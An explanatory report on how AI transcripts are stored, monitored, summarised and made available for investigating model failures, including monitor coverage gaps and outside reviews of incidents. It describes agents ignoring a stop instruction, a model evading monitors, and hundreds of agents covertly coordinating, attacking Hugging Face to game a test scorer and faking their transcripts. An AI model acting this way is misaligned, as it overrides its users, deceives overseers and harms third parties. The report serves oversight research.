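If a bank adopts one of these systems, the text of its staff's sessions is kept in storage that the bank controls. With Anthropic's system, that storage can be the bank's existing account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data. OpenAI requires customers who combine its system with zero data retention to set up their own storage. In August, OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the text and the customer controls the encryption keys.

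"Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing" can therefore leave more text stored than zero data retention alone, because a customer that used to log nothing now has to keep something. Gogia points out that no system can detect behavior over time without storing some of it.

The bank can hold the encryption keys in both designs. Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options. A customer that chooses its own storage but not fully automated review presumably still lets Anthropic's reviewers read flagged sessions.

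The AI company's software then reads the text. Anthropic's software analyses a "rolling window" of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. OpenAI's software looks for patterns across related interactions.

Software has to decrypt the text before analysing it. Neither company's announcement explains where this happens or how a customer could check that the software sends out only what the company promised. Gogia considers the design entirely feasible and thinks verification is the hard part.

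Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* discusses two existing techniques that could help, confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator can't inspect. Remote attestation gives an outsider cryptographic proof of which program is running there. The proof applies to one exact version of the program, so a customer would have to decide whether to trust each update. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges. OpenAI's August announcement mentions neither technique.

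When OpenAI's software finds something, the bank receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff don't see the text. If the bank wants to appeal or help with an investigation, it can share what it has.

Anthropic's system sends flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether it also receives copies of the flags, their categories or a count. There may also be exceptions to the rule that Anthropic's staff need not look. One partner said in the announcement that eight of its members had helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", but the announcement doesn't list them.

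The bank seems to control deletion too. The Stack reports that Anthropic's customers will store the data under their own retention policies. But software that compares data over a window of several weeks wouldn't work if a customer deleted everything each night, so Anthropic probably sets a minimum retention period. Its announcement doesn't specify a minimum or the length of the window. If OpenAI stores the text under the bank's keys, the bank could make it unreadable by destroying every copy of the keys.

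The biggest open question for alignment research may be whether the stored text includes the model's full reasoning, which both companies normally withhold from customers. If the reasoning goes into the bank's storage under the bank's keys, the bank might be able to read it. If it doesn't, nobody could recover it later, even if the bank shared everything it had.

### An agent that ignores an instruction to stop

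OpenAI and Anthropic justified these systems mainly by citing misuse, but both also mentioned agents that misbehave without anyone asking them to. Anthropic referred to "autonomous misbehavior". OpenAI gave the example of a system that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop.

Suppose the bank's agent is closing duplicate supplier accounts. An employee notices that it has closed one that wasn't a duplicate and writes, "Stop. Don't close any more." The agent replies that it understands, then closes 12 more.

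A classifier could detect this from a single request, without a month of stored traffic. The agent resends its history at every step, so the next request contains both the instruction to stop and a record of the accounts the agent closed afterwards. The classifier might miss the failure if context compaction had removed the employee's message, or if another agent had taken over the work without being told about the message. In those cases it would need some memory of what came before.

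OpenAI already runs a monitor of this kind. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) announced classifiers that check the reasoning and actions of GPT-6 Astra models and stop activity that may be unauthorised. The monitor looks for agents that misread instructions in risky situations, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. Closing supplier accounts would probably count as a risky situation.

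The monitor's coverage depends on how the customer connects to the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the monitor covers all external use of Astra with tools, but OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* states that it doesn't cover requests through the Chat Completions API, one of the company's main interfaces. On the Responses API, OpenAI can stop a session automatically only if the customer uses certain methods of carrying the conversation from one request to the next. Otherwise the monitor can only send alerts.

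The monitor also runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each action in advance, so the agent may have closed all 12 accounts by the time the monitor stops the session.

The bank would then receive an error message and, if it had set this up, an alert. The alert identifies the request and can include a short reason, but under zero data retention the reason may be blank. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that in such cases the company can't give a detailed account of what it detected, and the user can't resume the chat. OpenAI advises the customer to review the work the agent has already done. If the bank kept no log, it would know only that something had happened in a particular request, and would have to work out the rest from its list of closed accounts.

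Another weakness of live monitoring under zero data retention is that nobody can repeat it. When Anthropic discovered that its biological-weapons filters had been off for eleven months, it had a newer model read the stored conversations. If a live monitor misses a failure and nobody kept the text, a better monitor can't find it later. This limitation could become more important, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than its predecessor. Still, a company that expects its monitors to miss some failures has good reason to want to check the conversations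 again later.

Anthropic still runs real-time safety classifiers on traffic with zero data retention, but it doesn't specify in its rules for covered models whether any of these classifiers check for an agent that ignores its user.

### Reading the session and running it again

Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, an approved reviewer could read the bank's session if the automated systems flagged it. The systems probably wouldn't flag it, because it contains only supplier names and a polite promise to stop. Anthropic would then hold the evidence for 30 days without finding the failure.

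If the bank held the logs, its staff could read the session the same afternoon. They would know things that Anthropic or OpenAI could not easily learn from the text, such as whether the employee who wrote "stop" had authority over the task, or whether the bank's own instructions told the agent never to leave a batch half-finished. But they would be less able than those companies to explain why the model chose one instruction over the other.

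Answering that would require resampling. The bank has the text, but only the AI company has the weights. The bank could try a rough version of the experiment through the API while the company still offers that model. It might even be able to include the original reasoning without reading it, if it had saved the encrypted copies returned with each answer. But it couldn't edit that reasoning or examine the model's activations. A full investigation would need both organisations, and the bank would have to agree to share the session.

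### One case in each of ninety banks

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 business customers, each of which runs 10,000 agent sessions a month. If the agent ignores an instruction to stop in one of every 100,000 sessions, there will be about 100 cases a month. If the cases occur independently, about 905 customers will have none that month, about 90 will have exactly one, and about five will have more than one.

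Most customers who see a case will reasonably treat it as an odd accident, and none of them can tell that it happened 99 other times. This is the best argument for letting the AI company see transcripts from many customers. It applies to misalignment at least as well as to misuse, because cases of a rare model fault are scattered across everyone who uses the model, whereas an extortion campaign against one bank leaves many traces inside that bank.

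The AI company may not need the transcripts to see a pattern of failures. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each flag, and it knows how many requests it served. If flags for ignored instructions doubled in the week after a new model came out, OpenAI would have a reason to investigate.

But a count of flags is hard to interpret if nobody checks them. Suppose the scanner catches 80 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other sessions. The AI company would receive about 10,080 flags a month, and fewer than 1% of them would be real cases. If the number of real cases doubled, the number of flags would rise by less than 1%.

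Customers could solve much of this problem by checking the flags themselves. Ten thousand flags is a lot for one company to check, but only about ten a month for each customer. If each customer sent back one word per flag, "real" or "false", the AI company would learn that customers had confirmed 80 cases, without reading any sessions itself. The customers would have to apply the same definition of "real", and some would make mistakes. Neither company's announcement describes such a scheme, although both designs already ask the customer to review the alerts.

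Under Private Retention, OpenAI may store for automated review both flagged content and "a sample of requests". If OpenAI chose the sample at random, software could use it to estimate how often the monitor misses a failure, which it couldn't do with flagged content alone. OpenAI doesn't explain in its API documentation how it chooses the sample or how large the sample is.

### A search one year later

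The scanner in the example searches for a type of failure specified in advance. Suppose instead that nobody thinks to search for ignored instructions until December 2027, and researchers then want to know whether the December 2026 model also ignored instructions.

Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic would have little left except flagged sessions.

Researchers could find more failures if customers held the logs, even though that system is designed to protect privacy. A bank with its own storage can keep transcripts for as long as the law allows, and may want a record of what its agents did. If 30% of the 1,000 customers still had their logs and half of those agreed to a search, researchers could examine about 15% of the sessions. Those sessions would contain about 15 of the month's 100 cases, compared with almost none under the 30-day rule.

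The AI company would have to persuade 150 organisations, each with its own lawyers, to run a new scanner over old data. The systems now being built could make this technically easier, because the AI company's software will already have a way to read the storage. But customers agreed only to a search for misuse, so a search for the model's own failures would need a separate agreement, particularly in Europe, where the customer is usually the data controller.

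With zero data retention and no scanning system, the search depends entirely on what customers happened to log. Some customers would have good records, but the AI company would not know which ones.

The table compares the arrangements using the case of the agent that ignored an instruction to stop. It assumes that the AI company has permission to use the data for this purpose, which none of the arrangements guarantees.

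| Could the AI company... | 30-day retention by the AI company | Customer-held logs with automated scanning | Zero data retention alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| detect the failure? | Yes, if it scans for more than misuse | Yes, if the scanner covers this failure | Only while the agent is running |
| read the session? | Yes, for 30 days; longer if flagged | Only if the customer shares it | Only if the customer logged it and shares it |
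| replay it? | Yes, if the stored copy includes the full reasoning | Only with a shared log that includes the full reasoning | Unlikely, because customers rarely have the full reasoning |
| count cases across customers? | Yes | Only flags, if it receives them | Only live alerts |
| search for it a year later? | Only among flagged sessions | Yes, where customers kept their logs and agree | Only in logs that customers chose to keep and share |

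### Who should hold the text?

The AI company has the strongest case for holding transcripts when a failure is rare and nobody has described it yet. It can compare transcripts from thousands of customers, it has the model's weights, and its researchers know what misalignment looks like. A bank's security team is trained to catch thieves and careless employees, and might close the case once it had reopened the supplier accounts. But if the AI company stores the traffic of every bank, law firm and hospital it serves, the theft of that one collection would harm all of them.

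The customer has the strongest claim to hold the transcripts when they contain other people's secrets, because it has legal duties to its clients and can be sued or fined if their data leaks. It also knows what the agent was supposed to do. But a customer such as a bank gains little from helping an AI company find out why a model misbehaves, and it may prefer that nobody outside learns its agent closed the wrong accounts. Gogia observes that zero data retention moves the burden of investigating an incident without removing it. A large bank can take on that work, but a firm with 20 employees that bought an agent last month probably can't.

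Voluntary sharing is a compromise that OpenAI's design already allows. The bank keeps its text by default and shares a session when it sees a reason to. This lets the bank meet its duties, and a few complete transcripts may be enough to begin explaining a failure.

But the shared sessions would be a poor sample. OpenAI suggests sharing sessions to appeal against a flag, among other reasons, so many of the transcripts would come from customers who think the agent did nothing wrong. Customers would tend to keep embarrassing failures private. Suppose half of the 100 monthly cases are minor and half are severe, and customers share 20% of the minor ones but only 2% of the severe ones. The AI company would receive ten minor cases and one severe case. It might conclude that about 9% of these failures are severe, when the true figure is 50%.

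An agreement made before the customer knows which failures will be embarrassing could reduce this bias. The customer might promise to share every confirmed case of a defined failure, after removing its clients' details, or to let the AI company's software randomly choose which confirmed cases to share. In return, the AI company could offer a lower price or a full explanation of each failure. Some customers would still refuse, probably most often those with the most sensitive work, but the AI company would know how many had refused.

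## What can researchers outside the companies see?

AI companies ran most of the searches described so far on their own transcripts, which outsiders who want to check the results usually can't read. Some researchers get only summaries of conversations. Others work with transcripts that users have published or donated, and a few negotiate access to a company's records after an incident. Courts can also make a company hand over chats, but only to the parties in a lawsuit and under restrictions.

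### How Clio summarises conversations

Clio, the tool that Sharma and colleagues used, has Claude read conversations so that people don't have to. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Suppose a researcher wants to know what Claude does when it can't finish a task. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the analysis would go through four steps:

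1. The researcher writes a fixed set of questions, such as "What did the assistant do when it got stuck?", and Claude answers them for every conversation in a sample.
2. Software turns each open-ended answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups the answers with similar numbers. It simply counts the answers to multiple-choice questions.
3. Claude writes a name and a short description for each group.
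4. The system drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, or merges them with others.

The researcher receives the descriptions and the size of each group, but no transcripts.

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams design their own studies with the tool. It ran the studies on roughly 250,000 conversations per team, all from April and May. Stanford University and the University of Oxford studied Claude.ai conversations, and METR studied Claude Code conversations. The samples excluded business accounts and API traffic. The Claude Code sample also excluded users who had not let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions no such limit for the Claude.ai samples, so they may include users who refused, which would reduce the bias caused by leaving those users out.

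The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential work (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in over half of the conversations. This surprised the team because earlier research suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted.

In the Oxford team's early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. The results don't show which came first, since a friendly user may also make Claude warmer.

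METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. These results depend on Claude's guesses about how long each task would have taken without AI, although such guesses correlated with real completion times from an earlier study.

These are useful findings about how people use Claude, but none of the teams could open a conversation to check whether Claude had answered their questions about it correctly. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that this makes errors hard to catch. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks. The outside teams practised on WildChat, the public collection of chats, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had misled Claude.

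Questions about bad behavior are especially risky. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every conversation. It can also exaggerate, for example by calling ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". In an earlier check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description, but the check covered only topics, not judgments about the model's behavior. Anthropic advises researchers not to use the groups to measure how common a harm is.

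This is a serious limitation for alignment research. Suppose the tool reported 400 conversations in which "the assistant claims to have completed unfinished work". These might all be lies, all be honest mistakes, or include many cases in which Claude had finished the work and the grading model misclassified the conversation. A person could probably tell which after reading 20 of them.

Anthropic had limited control over the findings. Its contracts let it review the work only to protect users' privacy, check accuracy, and look for its own confidential information or information that could help people break its rules. It redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study and told the teams why. It has also published the outputs the teams received, so other researchers can reanalyse them.

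### Why a minimum group size hides rare failures

Anthropic has not published the minimum group size for these studies. Willison, in notes on a video about Clio, quotes a goal of at least 1,000 users in every group. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a behavior would have to appear in at least one of every 250 to form a group that large, even if each conversation came from a different user. A failure that occurred once in 1,000 conversations would produce only 250 cases, which the system would drop or merge into a broader group.

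A larger sample would help only up to a point. If the minimum group size is m and the failure rate is p, a researcher needs about m/p conversations before the failure can form its own group. The file-deleting failure occurs in one in 10 million conversations, so a minimum of 1,000 would require 10 billion conversations, or more than eight years of traffic on the service in the earlier example. A minimum of 50 would still require all of the service's traffic for five months.

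These figures hold only if the tool detects every case and puts them all in one group. In practice, it may split a behavior across several groups because Claude describes the behavior differently each time. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups, so a rare failure might appear in one study and be missing from the next.

A researcher who already knows what to look for could use a classifier to pick out suspected failures, then group only those. The tool would no longer have to group millions of ordinary conversations, but the minimum would still apply and the researcher still couldn't read the cases.

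Fixed categories can reveal more. Suppose the tool reports that users showed low frustration in 70% of a group of 100 conversations and medium frustration in 29%. Even if the system hides the "high" category, a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation unless it exposes something about an identifiable person or organisation. A researcher studying failures would know that the case existed but have no way to see it.

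Anthropic also had a team at Imperial College London try to identify users from the published groups. The team had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits. It identified nobody, but it linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the group's description contained distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to respond partly by substantially raising the minimum number of users. This should protect users better, but it will also hide more of the rare behavior that alignment researchers want to find.

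### What differential privacy would allow

A minimum group size comes with no mathematical guarantee, because a description of 1,000 people's chats could still include a detail from one of them. Differential privacy offers such a guarantee. It requires the result of an analysis to be almost as likely whether or not the data include any one record:

**P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record)**

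The same must be true with the two sides swapped. Smaller values of the privacy parameter ε give stronger protection. At ε = 1, one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7.

Suppose someone uses a test to determine from the published results whether a particular conversation was in the data. If the test gives a positive result 5% of the time when the conversation is absent, it can give one at most about 14% of the time when the conversation is present. This limit protects the user, but it also prevents a researcher from reliably detecting a failure that occurred only once.

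The limit rises quickly with the number of cases. At the same 5% false alarm rate, a test could detect a failure that occurred twice at most 37% of the time, and one that occurred three times at most 95% of the time. Practical systems may do worse than these theoretical limits.

Differential privacy could therefore work better than a large minimum group size when somebody has already defined the failure. A common method adds random noise to each count. At ε = 1, a true count of ten would usually come out between 8 and 12, whereas a minimum of 1,000 users would hide it. The count would still include the classifier's false alarms.

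Discovering an unknown failure is much harder. Urania, a system that Google researchers presented in 2025, produces summaries like Clio's but with differential privacy. It adds noise when it groups conversations, then describes each group using keywords common enough to stand out from the noise. If three users wrote that the model had "wiped" their files, the word would probably not appear in the summary, and readers would not know to look for the problem.

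The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each conversation counts as one record, someone with 200 conversations in the data gets much weaker protection for their history as a whole.

### Chats that outsiders can read in full

Researchers can read every word of a public transcript and show a critic the exact passage behind a claim. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their chats. Another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a demo of the open-weight model Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models' answers.

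| Collection | Source | Size | Consent | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Free ChatGPT service, 2023 to 2024 | 1 million conversations | Users agreed before chatting | Casual and creative use |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Vicuna demonstration and Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 1 million conversations with 25 models | The websites' terms of use | Hobbyists and researchers trying out models |
| Logs in the Stanford study, 2026 | People who reported psychological harm from chatbots | 19 people, about 390,000 messages | Participants provided their own logs | No comparison group of unharmed users |

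People who know their chats will become public are less likely to paste in an employer's code or describe a medical problem. Both large collections also lack long agent sessions and reasoning traces. Their prompts are still useful for testing new models, as in OpenAI's estimates of production failure rates, but the original answers mainly show how models behaved in 2023 and 2024.

Donated logs have almost the opposite strengths. Jared Moore of Stanford University and colleagues studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, including "delusional spirals", in which a person's false beliefs grow over a long series of conversations. Many came from a support group. Each person's logs contained about 20,000 messages on average, so the researchers could follow how a relationship with a chatbot developed, which Sharma and colleagues could not do with single chats.

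Moore and colleagues found that declarations of romantic interest and a chatbot's claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who talk for hours may be more likely to reach these subjects. Researchers can't tell which from these logs alone, but a comparison with equally heavy users who came to no harm would help. They also can't use the logs to estimate how many users are harmed, because the study looked for people who had already been harmed.

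Users can generally export their own chats, so they can donate them to researchers without the AI company's permission. Donation depends on the user realising that something went wrong and still having the conversation. It is therefore suitable for studying delusions that people later recover from but, like user feedback, it misses deception that users never notice.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders examine its transcripts. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use, which METR valued at about $400,000, of OpenAI's models.

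The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had used a store of software packages as a message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given an impossible task in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, and targeted Hugging Face's systems to find a way to fool the test's scorer.

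OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, the role of the test. The investigators were not to examine whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior. Those three questions probably matter most for preventing another incident.

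OpenAI's selection of transcripts nearly distorted the answers to the other questions too. On the first visit, the investigators received about 280 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

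OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The investigators already had some of these, and the new ones brought their total to about 1,300. This time they could trace nearly all of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set.

After the first visit, the investigators couldn't draw confident conclusions, and after the second, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. Once they had nearly complete transcripts, they could follow who wrote and read each message. They identified large joint projects and discovered that agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts. Their check worked because they could compare the transcripts with a separate record, the message board. Other investigators often have no such record, so they can't tell whether a company has given them 30% of the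 evidence or all of it.

### What the investigators still could not establish

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. METR could therefore read the agents' reasoning but could not rerun the main model with altered evidence, which Anthropic was able to do with Mythos 5. Anthropic's July mistake shows that a model's own explanation can be misleading. METR's findings about what the agents did are well supported by their messages and actions, but its explanation of why is less certain.

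The investigators also had too much text to read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They relied on summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. These summaries sometimes favored the attackers. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that the summaries were deliberately misleading, but couldn't rule it out.

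This makes it harder to interpret searches that found little. One search for agents that tried to warn a person about the attack found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. That is striking if correct, but a reader that overlooks deception might also overlook a warning. A second reading by a different company's model would be a good check.

The period under investigation ended on 13 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to a system that ran the message board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but it had no transcripts from those days to check them against.

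OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted the removal.

Investigators can also face subtler pressure than redaction. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and its openness about the gaps in the data makes that believable. But an investigator that needs a company's goodwill for its next investigation isn't fully independent, however honest its staff are.

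### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) was published on the same day as METR's account and covers much of what METR had agreed to leave out. METR had not seen it beforehand. It dates the first message on an earlier board to 12 May, during a training run, and reports that a team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant that activity was. They had the software store rebuilt, which erased the board, and testing resumed. Agents set up another board within days.

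OpenAI also searched its training transcripts. In a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and communicated without permission. Training then reinforced the probing, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the ExploitGym tests.

According to both accounts, impossible tasks played a large part. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The explanation about training is also plausible, but it comes from OpenAI alone. METR couldn't confirm it without the training transcripts, and OpenAI had adjusted its monitors with hindsight to catch the kinds of behavior seen in the incident.

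### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR's agreement with Anthropic about Anthropic's four break-ins is broader than its agreement with OpenAI. It lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic promised METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and promised to let its staff share confidential information. METR could therefore look for a wider pattern, which the OpenAI agreement ruled out. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of it.

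As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings on these incidents. The delay may just be due to the amount of material. Until a report appears, the evidence that the models were reckless comes from the company that trained them.

In October, Anthropic went further and announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. The terms of METR's work at the company have varied considerably. Under an earlier arrangement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing.

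METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other AI developers.

| Subject of METR's work | What METR could use | Company's control over publication | Published result |
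|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and interviews | Could redact non-public information | August 2026 |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Transcripts, including from outside the incident period, and interviews | Not specified in the announcement | None found |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report | The internal report | Could veto or redact, but did neither | October 2026 |
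| AI's effect on research at Anthropic | Extensive internal information | Could redact, and removed most of the key evidence | November 2026 |

Giving an investigator deeper access can thus leave other people less to check. METR was still free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. For incident transcripts, a company could also let a second outside team see the unredacted evidence and publish whether it reached the same conclusions. This would give readers an independent check without making the secrets public.
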